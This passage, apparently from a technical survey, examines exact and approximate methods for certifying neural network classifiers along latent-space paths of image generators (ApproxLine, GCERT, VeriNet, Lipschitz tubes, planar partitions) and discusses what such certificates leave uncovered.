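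They also ranked the generators using bounds on the mean fraction of the path where the detector was correct. Each bound took less than 50 seconds to compute. The bounds were too narrow for their width to have affected the ranking, but the test used only one face, and the ranking might differ for another.

The mustache test also used a single photograph, but with CycleAE₃₂. ApproxLine proved that 30 of the 40 attributes were right on the whole path, including "bald" and "young". One attribute that failed was "no beard", with a fraction between 0.83522 and 0.83528.

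If the answer for "no beard" changes only once on the path to e₁ + 2m, it changes after about 1.67m. The changed answer isn't clearly wrong, because many men with mustaches also have beards, and the mustache vector may well add some beard.

### GenProve and the case against interpolation

Mirman and colleagues present GenProve as a verifier for a wider range of changes, such as age and hair colour, with the same deterministic and probabilistic guarantees as ApproxLine. Hanspal cites a GenProve result in which deterministic verification succeeded on 23.8% of the queries for ConvMed, a model with 64,000 activations. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the queried claims were true, because even a verifier with perfect precision would certify only 23.8% if the rest were false.

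GCERT, the framework introduced in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, keeps the line segment but chooses it differently. Yuan, Wang and Su make three objections to GenProve's interpolation between an image and a changed version of it:

- The changed version may not exist. To make a standing dog lie down, one would need a picture of the same dog lying down.
- Other features may change along the way. A path between two orientations of a face may also change the person's apparent gender.
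- The images on the path may not lie between the endpoints in the intended sense. A path from a picture to the same picture rotated by 30° could pass through a rotation of 90°.

GCERT instead starts from one image and moves its code in a direction that represents the desired change. The directions should be independent, meaning that moving in one direction changes only the corresponding feature. They should also be continuous, meaning that the feature changes gradually, so that the segment produces all the intermediate images and no others.

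### How GCERT finds independent directions

For a given code z, GCERT computes the generator's Jacobian J, which contains the rate at which each pixel changes with each latent coordinate. It separates JᵀJ into a low-rank matrix and a remainder that it treats as noise. A singular value decomposition of the low-rank matrix then gives perpendicular directions. Those with non-zero singular values change the image, and the others leave it nearly unchanged. On CelebA-HQ, a set of larger face images, this gave about 35 directions that change the image.

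To change only the eyes, GCERT does the calculation separately for the eye region and the rest of the image. It takes a direction that changes the eyes and projects it onto the directions that leave the rest unchanged.

This method is limited because the Jacobian describes the generator only near z. In a ReLU generator, the Jacobian is constant on the linear piece that contains z and can change whenever the path enters another piece. A direction that does not change the mouth at the start of the path may therefore change it further along. Like attribute vectors, perpendicular directions can also mix features that occur together in the training images.

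### What the continuity penalty rewards

Yuan, Wang and Su define continuity through distances. For some constant C, the difference in meaning between two images must lie between 1/C and C times the distance between their codes. To encourage this, they retrain the generator G with an extra penalty. At each training step, they draw two codes z₀ and z₁ and a random λ between 0 and 1, and add

‖λG(z₁) + (1 − λ)G(z₀) − G(z₀ + λ(z₁ − z₀))‖

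to the usual loss. (The published formula has a minus sign in front of (1 − λ)G(z₀). That must be a misprint, because at λ = 0 the penalty would then be large for any generator, whereas the accompanying explanation requires it to vanish.)

The penalty is zero when the decoded image is the weighted average of the two end images, which is a cross-fade. It therefore favours the double exposures that a latent path is supposed to avoid. The usual training loss favours realistic images, so training reaches a compromise between the two. If the penalty were zero on every path, the generator would be affine and produce only cross-fades.

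Yuan, Wang and Su tested continuity on images of digits. They generated pairs of images that differed by, for example, a rotation of 30°, decoded random points between them, and measured the smallest rectangle around each digit. In all 10,000 checks for each type of change, the rectangle differed from an end image's by no more than the two end images' rectangles differed from each other. The checks cover only sampled points, so they don't prove continuity. A cross-fade might also pass, since the smallest rectangle around two overlapping digits may tilt at an angle between those of the digits' own rectangles.

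The proofs are valid for whatever images the segment produces. Whether those images include every rotation up to 30° and nothing else depends on training.

### From exponential to polynomial cost

Yuan, Wang and Su claim that GCERT reduces the worst-case complexity of complete certification from (2ᴺ)ᴸ to (N²)ᴸ, where N is the width of the widest layer and L is the number of layers. For fixed L, the new complexity is polynomial in N.

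The reduction comes from using a line segment as input, so any application of ExactLine has the same reduction. GCERT contributes the argument that one segment can represent an entire type of change.

Actual running times were short, though the worst case is much longer. Yuan, Wang and Su combined GCERT with ExactLine and certified four classifiers of digits on 100 images. The exact partition shows where a classifier's answer first changes, which gives the largest change to the image that the classifier tolerates. The table lists the averages.

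| Classifier | Rotation | Shift (pixels) | Scaling | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 41.1° | 6.5 | 32% | 0.98 s |
| 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 52.9° | 7.6 | 39% | 1.76 s |
| 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 72.3° | 9.1 | 44% | 3.86 s |
| Same, trained on altered digits too | 90.0° | 9.3 | 51% | 3.85 s |

They conclude that convolution, depth and training on altered digits all make a classifier more robust. The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because only the training data differs. The third classifier has more layers of both kinds than the second, so depth isn't the only difference. Each row covers only one network, so some of the gaps could also come from chance differences between training runs.

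### Narrower bounds on a different set of images

Yuan, Wang and Su also compared GCERT with DeepG, a verifier that encloses rotated or shifted images using linear constraints on the pixel values. They measured the distance between each pixel's lower and upper bounds, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

| Change | DeepG: mean distance, time | GCERT: mean distance, time |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 30° | 0.120, 2.12 s | 0.075, 0.16 s |
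| Shift up to 4 pixels | 0.144, 2.57 s | 0.087, 0.21 s |

GCERT's ranges are about 40% narrower than DeepG's. The paper's introduction gives an improvement of around 60%, which fits the same figures if it measures how much wider DeepG's ranges are. GCERT ran on a graphics card and DeepG on ordinary processors, so Yuan, Wang and Su don't attribute the difference in speed to their method.

The two methods also enclose different sets. DeepG's bounds cover every actual rotation of the image within the limit, while GCERT's cover the images that the generator produces. A generator that turned the digit by too little would give GCERT even narrower ranges. The table therefore shows that GCERT describes its own set of images tightly, but not that it describes rotation better than DeepG does.

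### Faces and bad weather

GCERT used GenProve to compute probability bounds for a face-recognition classifier, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. Yuan, Wang and Su changed one photograph in each of 100 pairs and bounded the share of changed images for which the classifier's answer stays the same.

| Change | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 97.6% | 100% | 2.4 |
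| Hair colour | 95.0% | 98.1% | 3.1 |
| Nose size | 90.3% | 95.2% | 4.9 |
| Eyes (closed, or with glasses) | 60.3% | 69.7% | 9.4 |

Changes to the eyes matter much more than the others, since their upper bound is below the lower bound for every other change. These bounds are much wider than ApproxLine's on CelebA, and the published formula may be part of the reason. Unlike ApproxLine, the formula doesn't split a piece at the decision boundary, so a piece on which the answer changes adds its whole weight to the width.

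Yuan, Wang and Su used a CycleGAN to add rain and fog to 500 road images, with an extra input controlling the strength of the effect. They analyzed the result with AI², a sound but incomplete verifier, and counted how often they could prove that the steering decision stayed the same.

| Weather | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5% | 80.3% | 70.9% |
| Fog | 96.2% | 75.2% | 61.7% |

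Some of the failures in heavy weather may reflect real changes in steering, and others may come from loose bounds. Sampling a few fog strengths for each failed image would have identified many of the real changes.

### Splitting the path before relaxing it

An obvious way to improve the convex methods is to cut the latent segment into short parts and run each method on every part. Mirman and colleagues' preprint doesn't report this baseline.

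We can try it on the toy generator from earlier, with pixels p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 1), and the detector score

d = 0.25 − q + ReLU(p − 1).

The true score is 0.25 for every x from 0 to 2. Zonotope analysis of the whole path, with x = 1 + ε₁, gives q = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ and ReLU(p − 1) = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₃. The ε₁ terms cancel in d, but ε₂ and ε₃ remain. The bounds on d are therefore −0.25 and 0.75, and the proof fails.

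We can now cut the path into three equal parts. No neuron changes sign on the first or last part, so the zonotope is exact there and gives d = 0.25. On the middle part, x = 1 + ε₁/3, and every ε coefficient shrinks to a third of its previous size. The bounds on d are then 0.25 ± 1/6, or about 0.08 and 0.42. The score is positive on all three parts, which completes the proof, even though neither cut falls on the generator's break at x = 1. Boxes need nine parts to prove the same result.

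Real networks should behave similarly once the parts are short. A zonotope loses precision only at neurons whose input may change sign. Each of these neurons adds an error of at most w/8 in either direction, where w is the width of its input range. Halving a part roughly halves both w and the number of neurons whose input changes sign within that part, so the total error falls to about a quarter. With boxes, the error falls only to about half, because boxes also lose the dependencies between neurons whose input never changes sign.

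Splitting the path also reduces the memory each zonotope needs. A zonotope stores a coefficient for each pair of neuron and shared variable, and each neuron that may switch adds a variable. The CelebA decoder's widest layer has roughly 60,000 neurons. If most of them may switch on the whole path, the coefficients take about 14 GB, compared with 24 MB if only 100 may switch on a short part. The zonotope methods that didn't fit on the card for CelebA might therefore have fitted after splitting.

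We can also get probability bounds this way by halving only the undecided parts, as PV does. Suppose the answer changes once along the path, and the analysis can decide any part that is at most 1/64 of the path and doesn't contain the change. Halving down to 64 parts takes 127 runs, including the failed runs on longer parts. Halving the one undecided part three more times takes 6 runs and leaves a width of 1/512, just below 0.002. The total is 133 runs of a fast method, many of which can be done in parallel.

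It is unclear whether 1/64 is realistic for the CelebA networks. If the parts had to be a thousand times shorter, this approach would do worse than ApproxLine. But the published experiments don't rule out 1/64, so they show only that a single convex set fails on these paths, not that convex relaxation in general does.

### General-purpose verifiers

Many current verifiers use an automatic strategy called branch and bound. Like PV, they divide a problem into smaller cases when its bounds are too loose. A case can be a smaller input region or an assumption about one neuron, such as "its input is positive".

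Hanspal ran a verifier of this kind, VeriNet, on decoders followed by a classifier that recognises gender in CelebA faces. Each query tested whether the classifier's prediction stays the same along the line between the codes of two images. Each row of the table gives the results for 100 queries. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

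| Image size and decoder | Activations | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels, tiny | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 219 |
| 64 pixels, deep | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 107 |
| 64 pixels, ResNet-18 | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | 90 |
| 128 pixels, tiny | 86,000 | 59 | 41 | 0 | 264 |
| 128 pixels, deep | 100,000 | 66 | 22 | 12 | 223 |
| 128 pixels, ResNet-18 | 475,000 | 0 | 21 | 79 | 124 |

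(The 5,000 in the first row looks too low, since the same table lists the classifier alone at 6,000.)

VeriNet settled all 100 queries on a network with 86,000 activations, not far below the 98,804 neurons in Mirman and colleagues' CelebA networks. But about 72,000 of the 86,000 activations were in the classifier, so the decoder was small. Each proof took about 33 seconds on a 24-core processor without a graphics card. As the decoders grew, VeriNet left more queries undecided, and with the largest ones it proved nothing, although those queries ran for around 800 seconds before it stopped.

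The FID column shows that the easiest decoders to verify also produced the worst images. At both image sizes, VeriNet couldn't prove a single query for the decoder with the most realistic images. Certifying a detector on poor images is less useful, so this limit is more serious than the network sizes suggest.

It is also unclear whether these queries were harder than ApproxLine's. Hanspal describes the input as a path, but the formula multiplies each latent coordinate by its own number between 0 and 1. Taken literally, the formula defines a box with the two codes at opposite corners. A proof for the box would be much stronger than a proof for the line, and some of the counterexamples could lie off the line.

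Hanspal proposes leaving the generator out of the proof. The method splits the classifier into an early and a late part and attaches an invertible layer after the early part. This layer's output serves as the latent space. To check a set of codes, the verifier only passes them back through the invertible layer and forward through the late part. For the 64-pixel classifier, VeriNet proved 99 of 100 queries this way in 0.4 seconds each, compared with 61 in 6.8 seconds each with the tiny decoder.

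The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the new latent space assigns different codes to the same photographs and the segments between those codes contain different variations. The proof also concerns the classifier's intermediate features, not decoded images. A decoder can turn a counterexample into a picture, but on CelebA only 34% of the decoded counterexamples still fooled the full classifier. For each of the others, a short search nearby found a counterexample that still fooled it after decoding.

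A fair test of ApproxLine against current verifiers would need rules like those of the annual competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams ran their tools on hardware of equal cost and chose their settings before the organizers published the final test cases. The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The road-scene benchmark described earlier includes a generator but no path from one scene to another.

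Nobody seems to have published a comparison of ApproxLine with a current branch-and-bound verifier on such paths. It would be easy to set up with α as the only input. The comparison should also include exact analysis in sections, which may be the strongest competitor on networks whose analysis ran out of memory in 2020.

Until someone runs this test, the case for a specialised line method rests on two properties. An exact piece adds nothing to the width even where the answer changes on it, whereas a verifier based on convex bounds has to keep splitting around every change. One exact partition also gives the results for all 40 attributes, while the verifier may have to split in different places for each. These properties save work when the answers change often. On a path where most answers stay the same by a comfortable margin, a general-purpose verifier that splits the path may do just as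 well, and it can also handle generators that end in a tanh.

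## What a certified path leaves uncovered

A latent path is a line segment, which has zero volume in a latent space with 32 or 64 dimensions. If we draw a code from a Gaussian distribution over the whole space, the probability that it lies on a certified path is exactly zero. Certifying a million paths doesn't change this, because their total volume is still zero.

A proof for the path also doesn't cover a code just beside it. For example, the score

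F(x, y) = 0.5 − 1,000,000 × |y|

comes from a small ReLU network, since |y| = ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y). Along the line y = 0 the score is always 0.5, so ExactLine proves that it is positive there. But the score is negative wherever y is more than 0.0000005 away from zero.

A ReLU network's output is continuous, so a score that is positive on the whole path is also positive in some neighbourhood of it. We can't determine the width of that neighbourhood from the exact partition, because the partition describes only how the score changes along the path.

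### Certified edges around an uncertified interior

Certifying the paths around a region doesn't certify the region. Take the score

f(x, y) = |x| + |y| − 0.5

on the square where x and y both run from −1 to 1. This is a ReLU network with four neurons. On every edge of the square, |x| or |y| equals 1, so the score is at least 0.5 and ExactLine can certify all four edges. At the centre, however, the score is −0.5. It is negative in the whole diamond |x| + |y| < 0.5, which takes up an eighth of the square.

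The four corners would be enough for a proof if no neuron changed sign inside the square, because the network would then be affine there. But the neurons change sign along the lines x = 0 and y = 0, which divide the square into four smaller squares. These meet at the centre, which none of the certified edges passes through.

A grid of lines like the one through the ACAS Xu network's input space would hit the diamond if its lines were less than one unit apart. But grids leave larger gaps in higher dimensions. In the square, no point is more than 0.5 from the nearest line of a grid with a spacing of 1. In a 32-dimensional cube of the same width, a grid with that spacing has about 2 × 10¹⁶ lines, and the centre of each cell is still √31/2, or about 2.8, from the nearest line.

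### A tube around the path

We can extend a certificate sideways if we know a limit on how fast the score changes in any direction. A number L is a Lipschitz constant for the score F if

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y)

for all codes x and y in the region of interest. Suppose the score is at least m everywhere on the path. At a distance r from the path, it is then at least m − Lr, which is positive as long as r is less than m/L. The certificate therefore covers a tube of radius m/L around the path. With m = 0.5 and L = 10, the radius is 0.05.

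The exact partition gives us m, since the smallest score on the path occurs at a cut or an endpoint, but it doesn't give us L. We could compute the gradient on each piece the path crosses, as for exact integrated gradients, but the largest gradient norm on the path is only a lower bound on L, because the network may be steeper on a piece the path never enters.

A tube has positive volume, but in 32 dimensions, a tube of length 2 and radius 0.05 fills only about 2 parts in 10⁴⁰ of the unit ball. The volume grows with the 31st power of the radius, so doubling the radius multiplies the volume by about 2 billion. Even so, the radius would have to be about 0.82 for the tube to fill 1% of the ball. The tube also covers very little probability, because a random Gaussian code with 32 coordinates is typically about 5.6 away from any given line through the origin, more than 100 times the tube's radius.

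A tube is still useful for codes that are supposed to lie on the path but don't quite. If a code's coordinates are no larger than about 2, rounding them to single precision moves the code by less than a millionth, so a tube of radius 0.05 easily covers the rounded codes. A tube of that radius around a chain of eight equal chords could also cover a curved path such as a 90° arc of radius 8, which stays within 0.04 of the chain.

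### What we know about L for generators

Calculating the smallest possible L for a ReLU network is NP-hard, and even approximating it well is hard in the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, therefore compute an upper bound, which is all a tube needs. Their method, ZLip, bounds L over a box of latent codes in three steps:

1. It passes a zonotope forward through the generator to bound every neuron's input. This shows which ReLUs have slope 0 throughout the box, which have slope 1, and which may have either.
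2. It passes a second zonotope backward from the pixels to the latent code, in the way that backpropagation computes gradients. Where a ReLU's slope is uncertain, it allows every value from 0 to 1.
3. It bounds the largest gradient in the resulting zonotope, measured by the sum of its absolute entries. Finding the exact maximum is again NP-hard, so ZLip solves a relaxed problem that takes linear time.

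For a generator, this bound limits the ratio of the total change over all pixels to the largest change in any latent coordinate. The table gives average bounds for boxes that extend 0.05 in each direction from a code.

| Generator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small VAE | 681 | 4,070 |
| Convolutional VAE | 875 | 5,970 |
| DCGAN (convolutional) | 434,000 | 2,110,000 |
| Feedforward GAN | 15,500,000 | 12,400,000 |

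Each bound took between 0.5 and about 10 seconds to compute. Fast-Lip, an earlier method based on intervals, took a fraction of a second, but its bounds were between 3 and 47,000 times as large.

If every latent coordinate moves by at most 0.01, the bound for the convolutional VAE on MNIST limits the total change across the 784 pixels to 8.75, an average of about 0.01 per pixel. For DCGAN, the limit is 4,340. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the total change can't exceed 784, so the DCGAN bound is uninformative for any move larger than about 0.002. Jordan and Dimakis suspect that the bounds grow with network size both because larger generators are steeper and because the bounds get looser.

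The radius also depends on the detector. Suppose the detector's score changes by at most 0.1 for each unit of total pixel change, and the margin m is 0.5. The pixels may then change by up to 5 in total, which allows a radius of 5/875, or about 0.006, for the convolutional VAE and about 0.00001 for DCGAN.

Multiplying separate limits on how fast the generator's and detector's outputs can change may give a radius much smaller than the true one. The toy generator from earlier has two pixels, p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 1), which together change by at most 2 for each unit of x. The toy detector's score, 0.25 − q + ReLU(p − 1), changes by at most 1 for each unit of total pixel change. The product is L = 2, so with m = 0.25 the radius is m/L = 0.125. But the score is 0.25 for every x, so the true radius is unlimited.

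Running ZLip on the generator and detector as one network would be better, and it is possible because the method also handles networks with a single output. The bound only has to hold near the path, so we could cover the path with small boxes. If no coordinate changes by more than 3 between the endpoints, 38 boxes of the size in the table cover every code within 0.01 of the path. At the speeds that Jordan and Dimakis report for generators alone, running ZLip on all 38 would take at most seven minutes.

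### Many random paths

We can also widen coverage by certifying many paths and drawing a statistical conclusion. Suppose we choose 100 pairs of photographs at random and certify the whole path between each pair. If the property held on fewer than 97% of all such paths, the probability of 100 successes would be less than 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the property holds on at least 97% of the paths. With one failure among the 100, we could say with the same confidence only that it holds on at least about 95% of them.

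Because the proofs cover whole paths, we can conclude that at least 97% of paths have no failures at all. If we had instead tested one random code on each of 100 paths and the detector had been right every time, we could conclude only that it is right on at least 97% of random codes from random paths, and it could still fail somewhere on every path.

However, this isn't a worst-case guarantee. Up to 3% of the pairs may fail, and someone could deliberately search for those failures. The result also doesn't extend to a different population of photographs. For example, each of Mirman and colleagues' pairs shows one person twice, so a claim based on them wouldn't cover pairs that show two different people.

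Raising 97% to 99.9% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 pairs with no failures. ApproxLine took just under 30 seconds per pair on CelebA, so testing them all would take about 25 hours on one graphics card. Exact analysis can be faster on smaller networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur partitioned 100 lines through their big CIFAR-10 classifier in about ten minutes, and at that rate 3,000 lines would take around five hours.

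Variation between pairs also limits what we can conclude from narrow probability bounds. Mirman and colleagues bounded the mean attribute consistency of their 100 pairs to within 0.002, but the mean over all such pairs is less certain. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each pair's value lies between 0 and 1, gives a 95% interval of about 0.14 on either side. The true uncertainty is much smaller if consistency varies little from pair to pair, but even a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a standard error of 0.005, more than twice the width of the bounds. In that case, analyzing more pairs less precisely would give a better estimate of the population mean.

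*Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) proposes combining proof and statistics in a similar way, but for small neighbourhoods instead of paths. It calls a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ, a random input to the generator has only correctly classified images within a distance ε of it. A random input may still fail this condition with probability up to δ, but when it passes, the guarantee covers every direction around it.

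### From lines to planes

Two directions of change span a flat region. For example, the codes

e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁) + βm,

with α between 0 and 1 and β between 0 and 2, form a parallelogram. If e₂ encodes the mirror image of a face and m is the mustache vector, the parallelogram combines every pose on the path with every amount of mustache.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool SyReNN partitions such a two-dimensional region exactly. For the square with the negative diamond, it would cut along x = 0 and y = 0 and then check the corners of all four pieces. The centre is one of those corners, so the check would find the failure.

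If a network has only two inputs, a flat region can cover every input of interest. In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) analyzed controllers such as one that balances an inverted pendulum from its angle and angular velocity. Starting from all permitted initial states, they computed every state the controller could reach after each time step. They verified significantly more steps than Reluplex within the same time limit, and found a counterexample for one of the controllers.

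Later tools extended the two-dimensional analysis to larger networks. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) finds where the neurons' switching lines cross, then searches the resulting graph for the loops that enclose each piece. Humayun and colleagues call it the first provably exact method of its kind, although SyReNN was already available. SplineCam took 134 seconds to find 132,000 pieces in a randomly initialized network with one layer of 1,000 neurons. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 pieces, roughly 400 times slower per piece.

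SplineCam can also produce points exactly on the decision boundary. In one digit classifier, some points on the boundary between "2" and "3" clearly looked like a 3, so the boundary was probably in the wrong place. Decoding such points from a flat region of latent codes would show people the images where the detector's decision changes.

The number of pieces is the main obstacle. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, counted the pieces on planes through the origin and two random MNIST images. A network with N neurons had about N²/2 pieces before training, and training changed this number little. The estimate also fits SyReNN's maps of the ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons. It gives about 45,000 pieces for a whole plane, and each map, which covers a bounded part of a plane, has 30,000 to 39,000.

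For the 98,804 neurons in Mirman and colleagues' CelebA networks, the same estimate gives almost 5 billion pieces on a plane, compared with about 100,000 on a line. Even at SplineCam's speed on the one-layer network, listing 5 billion pieces would take nearly two months. A parallelogram of face codes would contain only some of these pieces, but the analysis would be practical only if that fraction were very small.

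### Beyond two dimensions

The growth is easiest to see in a network with a single layer of N neurons. Each neuron switches along a flat boundary. If these boundaries are in general position (no special coincidences, such as parallel boundaries), they divide an n-dimensional space into exactly

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

pieces, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N neurons. The table applies this to just 40 neurons.

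| Input dimensions | Pieces |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41 |
| 2 | 821 |
| 4 | 102,091 |
| 8 | about 100 million |
| 32 | about 1.1 trillion |

Deep networks can have more pieces than this, but Hanin and Rolnick expect a typical one to have about as many as a one-layer network with the same number of neurons.

The pieces also become harder to store in higher dimensions. An ordered list of corners is enough to store a polygon, because neighbouring corners in the list share an edge. Sotoudeh and Thakur know of no equally compact format for higher dimensions. They tried splitting an n-dimensional shape by first splitting its (n − 1)-dimensional faces, and so on down to the edges, but keeping track of all the faces required too much overhead. An ordinary cube has 26 faces, edges and corners in total, while the equivalent count for a 32-dimensional cube is almost 2 × 10¹⁵.

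*Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (Berzins, 2023) avoids most of this bookkeeping by storing only corners and edges. For each neuron, its algorithm runs the network at every corner and finds the edges whose ends have opposite signs. It places a new corner on each of these edges, using the same crossing-ratio formula as ExactLine, then connects the new corners that lie on the same two-dimensional face. Methods that treat each piece separately compute the same new corner once for every piece that shares the edge, which can be 2ⁿ⁻¹ times in n dimensions.

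In two dimensions, Berzins's program was on average 20 times faster than SplineCam. It accepts any number of dimensions, and its running time is nearly proportional to the number of corners. But the number of corners grows so fast with dimension that he considers the method impractical above eight dimensions, even for small networks. His tests used networks with four layers of 10 to 40 neurons. In 32 dimensions, a cube has over 4 billion corners, while a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, has 33. Starting from a simplex instead of a cube would therefore help at first, but it wouldn't reduce the number of cuts inside.

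*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists several other exact algorithms, including some that start from one piece and move to its neighbours. Any algorithm that lists every piece must take at least as long as writing the list. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) names an efficient extension of SplineCam to higher-dimensional slices as future research.

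### Certifying a whole latent box

We can enclose the outputs of a high-dimensional region with boxes or zonotopes instead of partitioning the region. This covers a region with positive volume and avoids counting pieces, but the bounds are looser, and a claim about the whole region is stronger than a claim about a path through it.

As we saw with ApproxLine, a box around a path also contains codes whose coordinates come from different points on the path. If the endpoints encode two poses of one face, such a code may decode to another person or to no recognisable face. The property we want to prove may then be false or have no clear meaning in part of the box.

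Splitting the box into smaller parts tightens the bounds, but as with PV, a box with dozens of coordinates may need far too many parts. VeriNet's failures on the most realistic decoders may be an example of this problem, if Hanspal's queries were boxes, as his formula implies.

Small boxes are easier to certify but have the same coverage problem as tubes. A box that extends 0.05 in each direction from its centre fills about 2 parts in 10⁴² of the 32-dimensional cube from −1 to 1. A box has to be wide in nearly every coordinate to cover much of latent space.

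We could also certify a tube around the path directly, without computing L. The verifier's 33 inputs would be the position α along the path and a small offset in each of the 32 coordinates. We would split only α into short intervals, so that each verification covers a short piece of the path, and the offsets could stay small enough for reasonable bounds.

The generator's last layer is less of an obstacle here than it is for exact analysis. Zonotopes can enclose the curves of sigmoid and tanh outputs, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes as a fundamental challenge for verification. For example, if the input to a tanh lies between 0 and 1, Jordan and Dimakis's construction encloses the curve in a parallelogram with slope 0.76 and a height of only about 0.08.

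A more practical approach is to build a generator with very few inputs. *Generate and Verify* (2020) constructs an input space whose coordinates have a clear meaning, connects a decoder to the network under study, and verifies the combination on infinite sets of images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applies a similar idea to an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, and contrasts it with earlier proofs for line segments between latent codes of faces. With only a few inputs, splitting a box of inputs into smaller boxes is computationally feasible, and one proof can cover the aircraft's whole intended range of positions.

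But a generator with fewer inputs also produces less variety. If the aircraft's position alone determines the image, the generator can't show the same position in different light or with different shadows. Certifying a latent region, however large, doesn't cover real images that the generator can't produce. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method models the full range of images a system might encounter.

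### When a line is the right specification

A line suits a question about one continuous change that we can name in advance, such as whether a detector still outputs "not bald" as a particular head turns. Latent codes off the line then matter little, because they produce changes we didn't ask about. Many such changes have known directions in latent space. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) uses directions that earlier researchers had found in pre-trained generators for pose, facial expression and the orientation of cars. It argues that these cover a much larger range of variation than changes made directly to pixels, such as rotation or brightness.

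Certifying two changes along separate lines doesn't cover cases where both occur together. A detector may handle every pose without a mustache and every amount of mustache on a face seen from the front, yet fail on a mustache in profile. Covering these combinations requires analyzing a flat region that spans both changes, or a box with two inputs if the exact partition has too many pieces. For a question about people in general, certifying many random paths is more informative than certifying one path very precisely.

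A line is the wrong specification if an adversary may choose any direction. Suppose the score at some point on the path is 0.5 and its gradient has length 10. If the gradient stays the same nearby, an adversary can change the detector's answer by moving the code 0.05 directly against the gradient. Yet the score could stay constant along a path of length 5 that passes through the same point at right angles to the gradient, and that path's certificate would be valid.

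Certifying random lines through that point wouldn't reveal the danger either. In 32 dimensions, the slope along a random direction is typically about 10/√32, or 1.8, so the score would usually reach zero only after a distance of about 0.28. Nearly all lines shorter than that would pass, even though the adversary needs less than a fifth of the distance. Protecting against such an adversary requires a proof that covers a full-dimensional ball or box around the code. If the adversary can strike at any moment while the head turns, the proof must cover a tube around the whole path.
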